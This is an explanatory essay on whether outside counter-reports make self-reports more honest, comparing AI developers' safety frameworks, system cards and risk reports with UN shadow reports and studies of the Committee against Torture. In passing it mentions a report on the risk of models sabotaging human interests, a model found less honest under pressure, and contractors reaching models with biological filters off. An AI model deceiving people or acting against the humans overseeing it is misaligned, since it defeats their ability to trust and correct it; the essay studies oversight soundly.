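# Does counter-reporting by outsiders make AI developers' self-reports more honest?

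## Self-reports, counter-reports and three meanings of honesty

A self-report is an account that a government or company publishes of its own conduct or of the risks it creates. Governments that join a human rights treaty must submit self-reports to the United Nations every few years. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also published self-reports on the dangers of their models and on how well they keep their own safety promises. In both cases the author knows more than the reader and has reasons to look good. One remedy is the counter-report, an account by someone independent of the reporter that checks, supplements or contradicts the self-report. Civil society groups have filed counter-reports, known as shadow reports, with United Nations human rights reviews for decades. Outsiders have only recently begun to do the same for AI developers. Whether their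 work makes developers' self-reports more honest is an open question, partly because "honest" can mean several things.

### What AI developers publish about themselves

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first framework that September. Twenty companies have since promised to write one, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most frameworks are based on a threshold, such as a model's ability to give significant help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer promises to test for the ability and to add protections once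 a model comes near the threshold. All twelve companies describe safeguards for models in use, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. System cards have grown long, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. It covers topics ranging from virology tests to the model's honesty under pressure, which Anthropic found to be worse than in its other recent models. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

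A risk report is a developer's written argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic, for example, put the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires a risk report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must set out the threats, the evidence about each model, the protections in place, the remaining risk, and why the company thinks the benefits justify it. It must also record where practice departed from what the previous report described.

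Outsiders need different things to test a framework, a system card and a risk report. A framework is mostly promises, and showing that the company broke one requires records of what it did. A system card is mostly measurements, and checking them requires the model and the test. A risk report is mostly reasoning, which is easier to criticise just by reading the report, provided it states its premises.

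### Why readers can seldom check

Self-reports often leave out the premises behind their conclusions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that developers have information that everyone else, including governments, lacks. Publishing more does not close that gap by itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell whether a result would hold outside the test or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, because a full account of how a model's biological safeguards fail would help people who want to misuse it. Anthropic reserves the right to redact for that reason, and also to protect trade secrets and privacy and to meet legal obligations, but it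 undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists.

Loose wording also protects a developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework zero per cent for outside verification of its deployment safeguards. The developer had written only that, "as necessities dictate", it "may" show unredacted versions of its publications to vetted outsiders or government agencies, and it is hard to see what would break that promise.

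The nearest thing AI has to a formal counter-report is the external review, an outsider's published assessment of a developer's report, usually written with access to some non-public material. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covers the risk of Anthropic's models acting against human interests, came out in October 2025 with two reviews, one internal and one by METR. Anthropic now requires itself to get a full external review when a report covers a model able to automate AI research, as the company defines that ability, and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusion. It must also arrange a public or private review whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body in the company's governance, requests one. In a public review, the outsider sees a nearly complete text and may publish criticism, including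 of how Anthropic handled the review. But Anthropic picks the reviewer, subject to the Trust's approval.

How much such a reviewer could detect depends on the audit's level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues define four levels, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the upper two levels were not yet feasible, and they placed the best existing practice at the lowest.

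### The United Nations cycle

The human rights system has had much longer to develop a routine. Its reviewers are the treaty bodies, committees of experts elected by the states that joined a given treaty. The example below uses an invented country and follows the order of events in *Periodic reviews*, a guide from the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR) in Geneva.

The country's government first submits a state report on its laws, progress, difficulties and plans in carrying out the treaty. Suppose the government correctly states that the law forbids police officers to beat detainees. The committee responds with a list of issues, which is a set of written questions. It might ask how many complaints of beatings prosecutors received and how many officers courts convicted. The government replies in writing. Meanwhile, local groups send in shadow reports, perhaps with testimony from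 forty former detainees and the names of three police stations. Many groups also write earlier, while the committee is still drafting its questions. United Nations staff gather this material into a file on the country.

Committee members then question a government delegation in person at a public session, which the United Nations calls a constructive dialogue. They can ask about the three police stations by name. Afterwards the committee publishes its findings and recommendations, called concluding observations, which acknowledge progress, identify problems and propose practical steps. In this example, it might call for an independent complaints office. The government should then tell the committee in its next report what became of that office. The United Nations (2014) secretariat describes the whole review as a continuum, with each cycle building on the one before.

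Under simplified reporting, a variant of this procedure, the committee sends its questions first, and the government's answers count as the state report. The chairs of the treaty bodies have made this the default for periodic reports, according to a United Nations (2022) note. A group that wants to shape the questions must write before the government does. Since there is no state report to contradict at that stage, the group uses its shadow report to suggest what the committee should ask.

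Committees recommend that governments report every four or five years, but governments are often late, and the actual interval has averaged eight. In 2022 the treaty bodies agreed to an eight-year schedule, with follow-up reviews in between. A misleading sentence in a state report can therefore stand for about eight years before the government has to replace it. Anthropic would publish at least sixteen risk reports in that time on its schedule.

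### Accuracy, candour and conduct

The invented government's sentence about its law was accurate and told the committee nothing about the beatings. Separate words are needed for these things.

Accuracy is how well a report's statements match the facts. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview one day after publishing it. The card had included a quotation from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, and had not reflected the latest findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group whose work it cited. These errors were small and easy to fix, and they had nothing to do with hiding a fault.

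Candour is how far a report admits shortcomings, whether or not everything in it is accurate. In October 2024 Anthropic listed where it had fallen short of its own framework, in a note still on a policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests didn't use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic added that none of this posed more than minimal risk. The admission was candid, but readers had no good way to check whether the reassurance was accurate.

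Conduct is what the reporter does rather than what it says. Anthropic runs filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, those filters did not work on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse.

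That last case shows how the three meanings of honesty can diverge. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report put the risk at "very low" without considering the contractor platforms, so it was inaccurate, though nothing suggests that its authors knew. The August 2026 risk report was candid: it described the gap at length and revised the February verdict to "low". The conduct had already improved in April, four months before that report. Someone who scored only the two reports would conclude that the company was getting worse, since the second contains far more bad news.

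Most studies measure only one of the three meanings of honesty. Research on human rights treaties has mostly looked at conduct. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) built on earlier findings that state reporting is associated with better rights practices, and documented four ways in which reporting could help: it can socialise officials, build their skills, mobilise groups at home and develop the law. But better conduct does not prove that the reports are better, because an official may learn a lot about the country's prisons while drafting a flattering report about them. Disclosure indices for AI companies count what a company publishes. That is closer to candour but not quite the same, because a company can publish a lot without admitting anything. Accuracy is the hardest to study, because the researcher has to know the truth from another source. Field studies of factory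 pollution could do that by measuring the emissions.

### What a counter-report can change

A reporter who expects contradiction has reason to write carefully from the start. This deterrence is hard to detect, because if it works perfectly, the counter-reporter finds nothing to correct, and a researcher who counts corrections will conclude that counter-reporting was useless. Kolt and colleagues had a similar effect in mind when they argued that letting outside experts verify developers' safety claims would push less cautious developers to invest more in safety.

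A counter-report gives readers a second source, which helps them even if the self-report never changes. For example, METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this section of Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The reviewer also learns from the shadow report what to ask. A committee member in Geneva cannot walk into a police station in the invented country, and without the shadow report would probably ask about the text of the law. With it, the committee member can ask about three named buildings, and everyone in the room can recognize an evasive answer. This works only if the reviewer has the authority to ask questions and the reporter is expected to answer them. The United Nations procedure provides for both, but critics of an AI developer mostly cannot count on a reply.

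A developer under scrutiny can respond by disclosing less, either by redacting more or by leaving a topic out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) welcomed the August report for revealing a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, on the presumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers cannot test that presumption from the public text. Disclosure can also shrink across developers as a group. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average company score of 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 the year before and 37 in 2023. Part of the drop may be due to changes in the index, which used different questions and added companies for 2025.

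A developer can also promise less. Anthropic's framework once committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and describes its detailed safety goals as public goals rather than hard commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by analysts at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that it is better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice. That seems right as far as candour goes, but promising less also leaves a counter-reporter with fewer statements that could turn out false.

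### An invented example

The pull between lying, silence and confession is easier to see with numbers. The ones that follow are invented.

Suppose a developer knows of an embarrassing fault in its safeguards. Disclosing the fault would do the developer 4 units of harm, through bad press and lost customers. Saying nothing would do 3 units, because readers grow suspicious of a gap in the report. Falsely stating that all is well does no harm to the developer unless someone exposes the falsehood, in which case it does 20 units. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the expected harm from the false statement is 20 × *p*.

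| Situation | Candour | Silence | Misstatement | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of exposure, no duty to report | 4 | 3 | 2 | Misstatement |
| 30% chance of exposure, no duty to report | 4 | 3 | 6 | Silence |
| 30% chance of exposure, duty raises cost of silence to 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Candour |
| 10% chance of exposure, duty raises cost of silence to 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Misstatement |

When the chance of exposure is 10%, the developer does best to lie. If counter-reporters raise the chance to 30%, it does best to stay silent. More scrutiny would not make it candid, because even if exposure were certain, it would lose 3 by staying silent and 4 by being candid. With these figures, candour is the best choice only when a duty to report raises the loss from silence above 4 and the chance of exposure exceeds 20%, the point at which the expected loss from lying passes 4. The bottom row shows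 that the duty alone is not enough.

Real institutions affect each of these numbers. Outside reviewers with good access raise the chance of exposure. California's law requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework raises the penalty for silence, as does the treaty-body chairs' agreement to review states that send no report. Praise for a frank report, such as Mowshowitz's, lowers the penalty for candour.

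The same arithmetic applies to conduct. Suppose the developer could repair the fault before anyone writes a report. It will do so if the repair costs less than the cheapest alternative, which is 2 in the top row of the table, 3 in the next and 4 once the duty applies. So counter-reporting can improve conduct a little even where it leads the developer to stay silent rather than disclose a fault, and a study of the reports alone would miss this gain.

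The example assumes that the developer knows about the fault. In February 2026 Anthropic apparently did not know that its filters were off for contractors, so a penalty for lying would not have led it to disclose the gap in that report. Someone would have had to check the contractor platforms, and METR's review of the same report covered a different section, on automated research. An outside tip did alert Anthropic to a second failure on those platforms in April 2026. Contractors had obtained a key to models beyond their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview running without its biological filters.

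## The Committee against Torture: does repeated review change conduct?

States that join the United Nations Convention against Torture must submit a self-report within a year and another at least every four years. The Committee against Torture has reviewed these reports since the late 1980s, long enough for researchers to study whether more frequently reviewed governments go on to abuse fewer people. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, examined this question using the records of 154 states between 1988 and 2014. Their main estimate covers only the governments' conduct and does not measure the honesty of their reports. Creamer and Simmons describe the work as the first systematic study of how self-reporting under a treaty affects human rights outcomes.

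They expected an effect because torture depends partly on ignorance. Officials tend to find torture worthwhile when they are confident that it works, when nobody who could punish it knows about it, or when few people think it wrong. A review can change the last two conditions. The government's report, the committee's questions and the rival accounts from outsiders make facts public, and the committee's recommendations explain what counts as torture under the treaty. In 2006 the committee told the United States that its definition of mental torture was too narrow. Lawyers, journalists and legislators at home can then use both the facts and the recommendations against their own government. On this theory, a review can help even if the government's report is evasive or false.

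### Comparing like with like

Creamer and Simmons measured conduct with a score developed by the political scientist Christopher Fariss. It covers several kinds of abuse, including torture, disappearances, arbitrary detention and killings by state agents. It also corrects for changes in monitors' standards. Without this correction, a country that abuses fewer people can keep getting the same poor marks because monitors have become stricter. The score's breadth is a drawback, because a government could raise its score by ending disappearances while its police kept beating suspects.

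The raw trends suggest that review helps. States that never reported started out with better scores than the states that did, but by 2014 the states that had taken at least a moderate part in the process had overtaken the non-reporters. The steadiest improvers were among the 53 states that had completed three or more full cycles. But all the groups improved, and a simple comparison could mislead, because whatever leads a government to take part in review may also reduce torture. A capable civil service, for example, makes it easier both to write reports and to train police.

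Ordinary statistical controls are unreliable when such factors change over time. For example, a first review might lead a government to set up a national human rights institution, an official watchdog that is usually independent of ministers. The watchdog then reduces abuse and makes a second review more likely. An analyst who ignores the watchdog will credit the second review with improvements the watchdog caused, but one who compares only countries with the same kind of watchdog will miss part of the first review's effect.

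To deal with this, Creamer and Simmons first estimated how likely the committee was to review each country in each year, given the country's circumstances and past reviews. They then gave more weight to countries whose actual review history had been unlikely. An invented example with one year and 200 countries shows why this helps. The committee reviews 80 of the 100 countries with strong institutions and 20 of the 100 with weak ones. A review raises a country's score by 0.2, and strong institutions raise it by 1.

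| Group | Countries | Average score | Chance of what happened | Weight per country | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong institutions, reviewed | 80 | 1.2 | 80% | 1.25 | 100 |
| Strong institutions, not reviewed | 20 | 1.0 | 20% | 5 | 100 |
| Weak institutions, reviewed | 20 | 0.2 | 20% | 5 | 100 |
| Weak institutions, not reviewed | 80 | 0.0 | 80% | 1.25 | 100 |

Without weights, the reviewed countries average 1.0 and the others 0.2, so a review seems to add 0.8, four times its true effect. Each weight in the table is 1 divided by the chance that a country would have the review status it actually had. After weighting, strong and weak institutions are equally common in both groups. The averages become 0.7 and 0.5, and the difference is the true effect of 0.2.

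With many years of data, the method multiplies the yearly chances together, so a country's weight depends on how likely its whole run of reviews was. It avoids both mistakes by using the watchdog each year to predict the next review, but not holding it fixed in the final comparison. Creamer and Simmons used stabilised weights, which keep a few very unlikely histories from dominating the result. Their predictors included a country's income, population, whether it had a watchdog, how much economic data its government published, how democratic it was and whether it had recently become more so, which treaties it had joined, how many states in its region were reporting, and its own past score.

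But weighting can balance only factors that have been measured, and Creamer and Simmons acknowledge that no dataset records a government's will to reform. A new minister who wants to reform the prisons may also be keen to report on them, in which case the effects of the minister's decision would be wrongly attributed to the review.

### One review and many

A single review raised a country's score two years later by an estimated 0.150, which is barely distinguishable from zero and, in some alternative versions of the model, not distinguishable at all. The history of reviews mattered more. A country that had gone through one additional review scored about 0.235 higher than one that had not, and if reviews had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The main findings were the same for scores three or four years later.

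Zero on the scale is the average for all countries and years, and one unit is one standard deviation. Argentina's score rose by 0.267, from 0.437 to 0.704, between 2004 and 2005, when President Néstor Kirchner was removing authoritarian figures from the leadership of the army and police. One more review is associated with an improvement almost as large. The committee may have contributed to Argentina's rise, however, because it had sent the country recommendations in November 2004.

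Creamer and Simmons also calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to undermine the larger estimate, 0.235. If countries with an extra review would have scored higher anyway, for reasons missing from the data, the estimate would remain significant at the 5 per cent level until that difference reached 0.1, and at the 10 per cent level until it reached about 0.16. They describe these thresholds as a bit less than a third and a little more than half of the effect. The correct shares are about 43 and 68 per cent, so the result is somewhat more robust than their wording suggests.

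The estimate is still not very sturdy. Ukraine's score rose by 0.185 between 2004 and 2005, after the Orange Revolution brought an opposition candidate to power. A head start of just over half that size would leave the estimate positive but no longer significant at the 5 per cent level, so an effect of zero would no longer be implausible. A government that had privately decided to reform its police before it went to Geneva might well have such a head start. This is less of a worry because countries with better records were not more likely to report, and the countries that never reported had started out ahead. But neither fact rules out such a head start, because a country may have had an average record until a reforming minister took office.

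Several reviews could plausibly do more than one. Committee members who know a country from earlier rounds can make more concrete recommendations, and a government finds it harder to break a promise it made in public four years ago. But the estimate is an average, so it does not show whether a fifth review adds as much as a second.

The 0.235 estimate also covers each round of review as a whole, from the state report to the recommendations. Creamer and Simmons compared countries that went through more rounds with countries that went through fewer. They did not compare rounds that had shadow reports with similar rounds that had none. If the estimate is right, counter-reporting could account for nearly all of it or almost none.

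### Who writes shadow reports on torture

The committee began to post shadow reports systematically only in 2007, so Creamer and Simmons counted them for only the last eight years of their study, 2007 to 2014. Across the 49 reporting cycles they examined from that period, the committee typically received more than five shadow reports for each state report. In all but two of those years, more came from organisations based in the country under review than from international ones such as Amnesty International or Human Rights Watch. Most local reports were written by broad coalitions, so the count understates how many local groups took part.

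Outsiders filed more shadow reports on governments with worse records. Organisations made hardly any effort where torture was rare, but where it was more regular, the committee tended to receive two or three local reports. Local groups were much more reluctant than international ones, however, to write about governments that torture systematically, since doing so may put their members' freedom at risk. The committee therefore receives fewer local reports from the countries where a false self-report could conceal the most.

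Committee members refer to shadow reports when questioning government delegations and often rely on them when writing recommendations. Local groups have regularly shown that protections a government described on paper did not exist in practice, such as protections against ill-treatment for people with disabilities in Mexican institutions.

The study comes closest to addressing honesty in a footnote. Creamer and Simmons had separately scored the quality of state reports, and they found practically no relation between a report's quality and the number of shadow reports filed against it. They conclude that civil society groups write in response to how a government treats people, not to rebut a whitewashed report.

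That reading is plausible, but it concerns the groups' motives and does not show whether a government that receives five shadow reports writes a franker report the next time. The lack of a correlation also does not mean that shadow reports have no influence. Governments that expect contradiction might write more carefully, while governments with a lot to hide might both attract more shadow reports and write worse reports of their own. These tendencies could cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero even if shadow reports had an effect.

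To separate them, a researcher would have to follow the same governments from one report to the next. Ideally, the number of shadow reports a government faced would change for a reason unrelated to its conduct, such as a foreign foundation starting or stopping its funding of a local group. The researcher could then check whether the next state report admitted more. The 2019 study does not do this.

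### From shadow report to law

Creamer and Simmons looked more closely at Latin America, where they thought their theory had a good chance of holding. Torture had been a serious problem there, but the region also had fairly democratic institutions, active civil society and a reasonably free press. Two of their cases show how a shadow report can spread.

Ecuador submitted a report in 2009, and a local organisation, the Foundation for Integral Rehabilitation of Victims of Violence, responded with a shadow report describing ill-treatment in places of detention. The committee discussed the matter in November 2010. In its public concluding observations that December, it noted that the information from shadow reports was very different from the government's. The published account does not cover what Ecuador wrote in its next report or whether treatment in detention improved.

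In April 2009 Chilean civil society organisations told the committee, among other things, that Chile's legal definition of torture did not match the treaty's. The committee put that point at the top of its recommendations in May. By September President Michelle Bachelet had presented a draft law to correct the definition and had mentioned the committee's recommendations.

The bill never passed the Chamber of Deputies. In September 2014 ten left-wing deputies introduced a new one, again with the stated aim of complying with the recommendations, and the Chamber approved it. The bill stalled in the Senate in 2016 over an article that would have ruled out amnesties, pardons and statutes of limitations for torture. Senators from both right and left objected that the article contradicted other parts of the penal code. The bill became law without the article that November, seven and a half years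 after the civil society report.

Chile is good evidence that legislators listened to the committee. It is weaker evidence for the value of the counter-report, because a criminal code is public. Committee members could have compared its definition with the treaty without help, and they might have made the same recommendation. Local groups may have mattered more for the pressure they applied than for the information they provided. The new law also doesn't show that conduct changed, since police officers could still beat detainees after the definition changed. It came two years after the study's data end, so it cannot have contributed to the statistical result.

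Argentina was slower still. In 2004 the committee asked it to create a body that could inspect prisons and investigate alleged torture. Little happened in the legislature until 2012, when a United Nations subcommittee on torture visited the country. A senator then urged colleagues to act fast because the subcommittee would return, and the bill passed. Creamer and Simmons credit the visit with directly spurring the draft law. This suggests that written recommendations may need to be backed by visits.

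Newspapers publicised the reviews in some countries. Creamer and Simmons searched the three largest papers in each of fifteen Latin American states and found that coverage peaked in the year of a review and continued into the following year. Venezuelan papers barely mentioned the process until the 2014 review, which 25 articles covered. In Mexico, many articles in *La Reforma*, a paper for business readers, criticised the government or pointed out where its report and the shadow reports disagreed. Brazil, Ecuador, Peru and Bolivia had much less coverage, largely because the committee had reviewed them less often.

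### The sceptics

Many scholars doubt that human rights treaties do much good. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) found that countries that had ratified treaties generally had better human rights ratings than those that had not. After she accounted for other influences, however, ratification was fairly often associated with worse ratings than expected, except in fully democratic countries. Writing for general readers in *The Wilson Quarterly*, she added that states that had joined the Convention against Torture, including China, Turkey and Algeria, were on average nearly impossible to distinguish from states that had not.

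One explanation is that joining a treaty demands little of a government. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) argued that governments often ratify treaties as window dressing, and that this can make abuses worse. In *Justice Lost!* (2007), they added that human rights law seems to work best in stable or consolidating democracies and in states with strong civil society activism. It may therefore fail in the states that most need reform.

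These findings are about joining a treaty, whereas Creamer and Simmons studied what happens to states after they join. Both can be right if states that report repeatedly improve but many others rarely report, since ratifying states may then look no better on average than non-ratifying ones. The measurements also differ, because Hathaway wrote twelve years before Fariss published the corrected score. She would have had difficulty seeing any improvement that stricter monitoring had masked.

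Her work does count against the idea that a promise alone changes conduct. The warning in *Justice Lost!* also fits the shadow-report data, in which local groups report less where torture is systematic. Creamer and Simmons themselves accept that the risk of repression tends to outweigh the benefits of mobilisation in a stable autocracy.

Other sceptics have studied reporting itself. Emilie Hafner-Burton wrote in 2013 that the reports "often don't seem to lead to results that matter", a view that Creamer and Simmons describe as an informal and untested consensus. *How Effective is the United Nations Committee Against Torture?* (McQuigg 2011) tested something close to this view by tracing how eight Western European states had responded to the committee's comments. McQuigg found a substantial impact in four states, a limited one in two, and little or none in the other two. She was rightly concerned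 by this result, since Western European states ought to find compliance easy, but a substantial impact in half of the sample does not show that the process failed.

The most detailed study, Krommendijk's *The domestic effectiveness of international human rights monitoring in established democracies* (2015), also seems the most discouraging at first. It examines what happened to recommendations from six treaty bodies in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland. Krommendijk chose these countries because he expected the process to work there if it worked anywhere.

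He counted a recommendation as effective only if the government had acted at least partly because of it. He looked for explicit links in bills and policy papers, checked whether the measure came soon after the recommendation, and interviewed 175 officials, campaigners, politicians, lawyers and others. Out of more than 1,000 recommendations since the mid-1990s, over 900 had had no effect. He found only 74 measures that the committees had helped bring about.

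The Committee against Torture had a slightly higher share of effective recommendations than the other committees, with nine out of 109, or about one in twelve. Four of the nine were in New Zealand, four in Finland and one in the Netherlands. Krommendijk warns against relying too heavily on such percentages, partly because a single paragraph often contains several recommendations and a commissioned study counts as much as a new law.

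Recommendations most often failed because they were vague. A government advised to continue strengthening the machinery against discrimination, for example, could reply that it was already doing so. Governments rejected other recommendations outright, as New Zealand did when it kept its police tasers.

Officials also complained about the committees' use of counter-reports. In an internal briefing, officials at New Zealand's Ministry of Women's Affairs objected that the committee on discrimination against women had given "undue weight" to civil society material without supporting evidence. Krommendijk thinks officials were partly sincere and partly looking for reasons to ignore advice they disliked. A factual error in a counter-report gives a government an excuse to dismiss the accurate parts too, so counter-reporters have to be more careful than the governments they criticise.

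Domestic lobbying mostly explained which recommendations succeeded. A committee's standing with officials explained little. Officials thought better of the Human Rights Committee than of the committee on children's rights, yet the children's committee accounted for 33 of the 74 measures and the Human Rights Committee for four. Large, well-funded organisations backed children's rights.

In New Zealand, a Green member of parliament announced a bill against the corporal punishment of children three days after the children's committee had recommended a ban for the second time. Campaigners had been working on the issue since before the first recommendation in 1997, and the law did not pass until 2007. The committee's recommendations gave the campaigners another argument. This is close to what happened in Chile, and it supports the theory that review works by helping people at home, though the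 totals show that it rarely does so.

In one exception, also from New Zealand, the Committee against Torture persuaded officials directly. In 2009 the committee expressed concern that the authority investigating complaints against the police employed current and former police officers. Officials were reluctant to act because parliament had only recently changed the law to make the authority more independent. But the authority's chair, a judge, worried about how the criticism would affect its reputation, and a large overhaul of staff followed. The same review prompted an official in the prison service to start human rights training for prison staff. The official's department had sent people with operational experience to Geneva, which made the discussion there more technical and better informed.

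Krommendijk's one in twelve conflicts less with Creamer and Simmons's 0.235 than it seems to, because the studies measured different things. Krommendijk counted government measures traceable to a particular recommendation, while Creamer and Simmons measured how a country's record changed overall. A review could make police commanders more cautious without leading to any legislation. The studies also looked at different countries. The Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland had little torture to begin with, and so little room to improve. Chile and Mexico had serious abuse and people who were free to campaign against it, and review probably has the most effect where both are present.

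The statistical finding still needs independent confirmation. Creamer and Simmons have made their data public, but no other team appears to have published a re-estimate since 2019. A newer collection edited by Heyns, Viljoen and Murray, *The Impact of the United Nations Human Rights Treaties*, traces the effects of nine treaties in 20 countries. Case studies like these can show how a recommendation reached a ministry or a court, but they cannot establish whether the average effect of an extra review is real.

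Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, studies a different United Nations body, the Human Rights Council, and argues that states respond to monitoring strategically, adopting some visible measures to signal that they intend to comply. Some of the successes described above could be such signals. Finland made torture a separate criminal offence in 2010, and Krommendijk counts this among the few changes that governments made without much lobbying, because it required almost nothing of the government and people involved saw it as largely symbolic. Chile's reform was far more contested, but it too changed the criminal code first. Counting the prosecutions under each law would better show whether it changed what police officers do.

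## Scoring state reports under four treaties for candour

Creamer and Simmons's estimate for torture concerns what governments did. To find out whether governments also became more candid, the two researchers read the governments' reports. In *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (2015), they scored all 313 reports that the Committee against Torture had received by January 2012. *The Proof is in the Process* (2020) covered four treaties, on civil and political rights, women's rights, torture and children's rights.

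Creamer and Simmons acknowledged in *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (2018) that critics widely regard state reports as a whitewash. Reports under the torture treaty are a hard test for anyone trying to prove the critics wrong, because the treaty covers prisons, policing and internal security, where governments have a lot to hide, and committee members have few ways to check what a government tells them.

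### How the scale works

The scores measure candour, and Creamer and Simmons state that the scores do not measure accuracy. A government scores well by criticising itself. The scale for the torture treaty treats flaws in the law separately from flaws in practice, and includes a further score for how the government answers the committee's earlier concerns.

| Points | Flaws in law | Flaws in practice | Earlier concerns |
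|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Good news only | Nothing about practice | Ignored, or mentioned in passing |
| 1 | Mostly good news | Good news only | Questions answered, but no action described |
| 2 | Flaws admitted fairly systematically, with plans to fix them | Mostly good news, with some flaws admitted | Some concerns addressed, but mostly to defend current policy |
| 3 | (not used) | Flaws admitted systematically, with plans to fix them | Action described on most concerns |

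A passing remark that the country's law has no definition of torture earns no points, while a thorough discussion of the gap earns one. The government gets two points if it also says what it is doing about such gaps, such as drafting a bill. The score for practice works in the same way but concerns what officials do. Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, complained in 2000 that the United States filled its reports with extracts from legislation. A report containing only such extracts would score zero for practice.

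The 2015 version adds one point for relevant statistics, so a first report can earn up to six points. Later reports can earn up to nine, because only they can address earlier concerns.

A government can earn four of the nine points without admitting anything. It gets one point for describing its practice, even if it describes only good practice, one for supplying some statistics, and two for giving reasons for rejecting the committee's criticisms. The score for answers therefore measures engagement with the committee, which a government can do without being candid.

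Admitting a serious fault also adds no more to the score than admitting a small one. Creamer and Simmons counted small admissions, such as too little food for prisoners or too little training for police, so that governments with good records could score well. A government could therefore score well by writing at length about poor prison meals while leaving out its use of electric shocks.

### Scoring an invented risk report

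The scale also fits a developer's risk report, if the company's written policy takes the place of the law and an outside reviewer takes the place of the committee. The two passages below are invented, and describe the same year at the same company. This is Passage A:

> Company policy requires staff to test the final version of every model before release. They did so for all four models this year, and no model came near the danger threshold. We are grateful to the outside reviewer for commenting on last year's tests.

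And this is Passage B:

> Our testing policy fails to set how long a test must last or who approves the result. A draft revision covers both points. Two of this year's four tests ended a day early because staff ran out of computing time. That was our failure, and we have since reserved more capacity. Last year's reviewer asked us to give testers longer and to publish the test questions. We have doubled the time and will publish the questions in June.

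Excluding the point for statistics, Passage A scores 1 out of 8. It gets no points for policy, one for mentioning practice at all, and none for thanking the reviewer. Passage B scores all 8, with two points for policy, three for practice and three for its answers.

Now suppose that staff tested an out-of-date version of one of the four models, and that managers knew. Passage A then contains a lie, but passage B doesn't, because it never mentions which version staff tested. B is correctly scored as the more self-critical passage, but it gets full marks while hiding the worst fault of the year. A scores 1, the same as it would if staff had tested the right version every time and every word of it were true. A counter-reporter with the company's test logs could tell these cases apart, but someone who scores only the text could not.

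The scale gives points to a developer that finds a fault and describes it at length, as Anthropic did in August 2026, whereas a simple count of bad news would wrongly lower its score.

### Why the scores rose

Creamer and Simmons (2020) found that governments admitted little in their early reports. Candour and responsiveness to the committees then mostly rose, except recently in the reports on children's rights and on civil and political rights. According to an erratum, the journal misprinted three of the article's graphs because of production errors and had put corrected versions online by April 2020.

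The exception for children's rights counts somewhat against the idea that outside pressure caused the rise. In Krommendijk's three countries, the children's committee had well-funded allies and prompted the most government measures. If such allies also made governments more candid, reports to that committee should have been among the least likely to disappoint. But three wealthy democracies are weak evidence about the whole world, and a government can act on a recommendation without becoming more candid.

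Part of the rise in the 2015 article comes from how the scores were averaged. Creamer and Simmons plotted yearly averages of the torture scores that combined first reports, which can earn up to six points, with later ones, which can earn up to nine. The later reports earned an average of 1.6 points for answering the committee's concerns, so the yearly average would have climbed as second and third reports became more common, even if no government had become more candid. Scoring candour and responsiveness separately avoids this problem.

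Average scores can also rise because the least candid governments stop reporting. Suppose ten governments submit first reports, and five score 1 and five score 5, for an average of 3. If the five that scored 1 never report again and the other five score 5 again, the average for second reports is 5, although no government has become more candid. Creamer and Simmons raise this possibility themselves, and it is a serious one because the committee had received only 313 of the 506 reports due.

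The instructions to governments changed too. Creamer and Simmons date the United Nations' harmonised guidelines, which told governments what to put in reports to any of the committees, to 2004, but point out that scores on torture had already risen noticeably between 1994 and 2004. The guidelines may explain even less than those dates suggest. In November 2007, the United Nations had only recently written to all governments recommending them, and the committee on women's rights was still revising its own guidelines (UN Geneva, 2007).

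A bigger change to torture reports came in May 2007, when the UN Committee against Torture (2007) began a trial of simplified reporting, in which the committee sends its questions before a state writes its report. By May 2011, 53 of the 75 states offered the procedure had accepted it, according to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Meets with States Parties to Discuss Its Working Methods* (2011).

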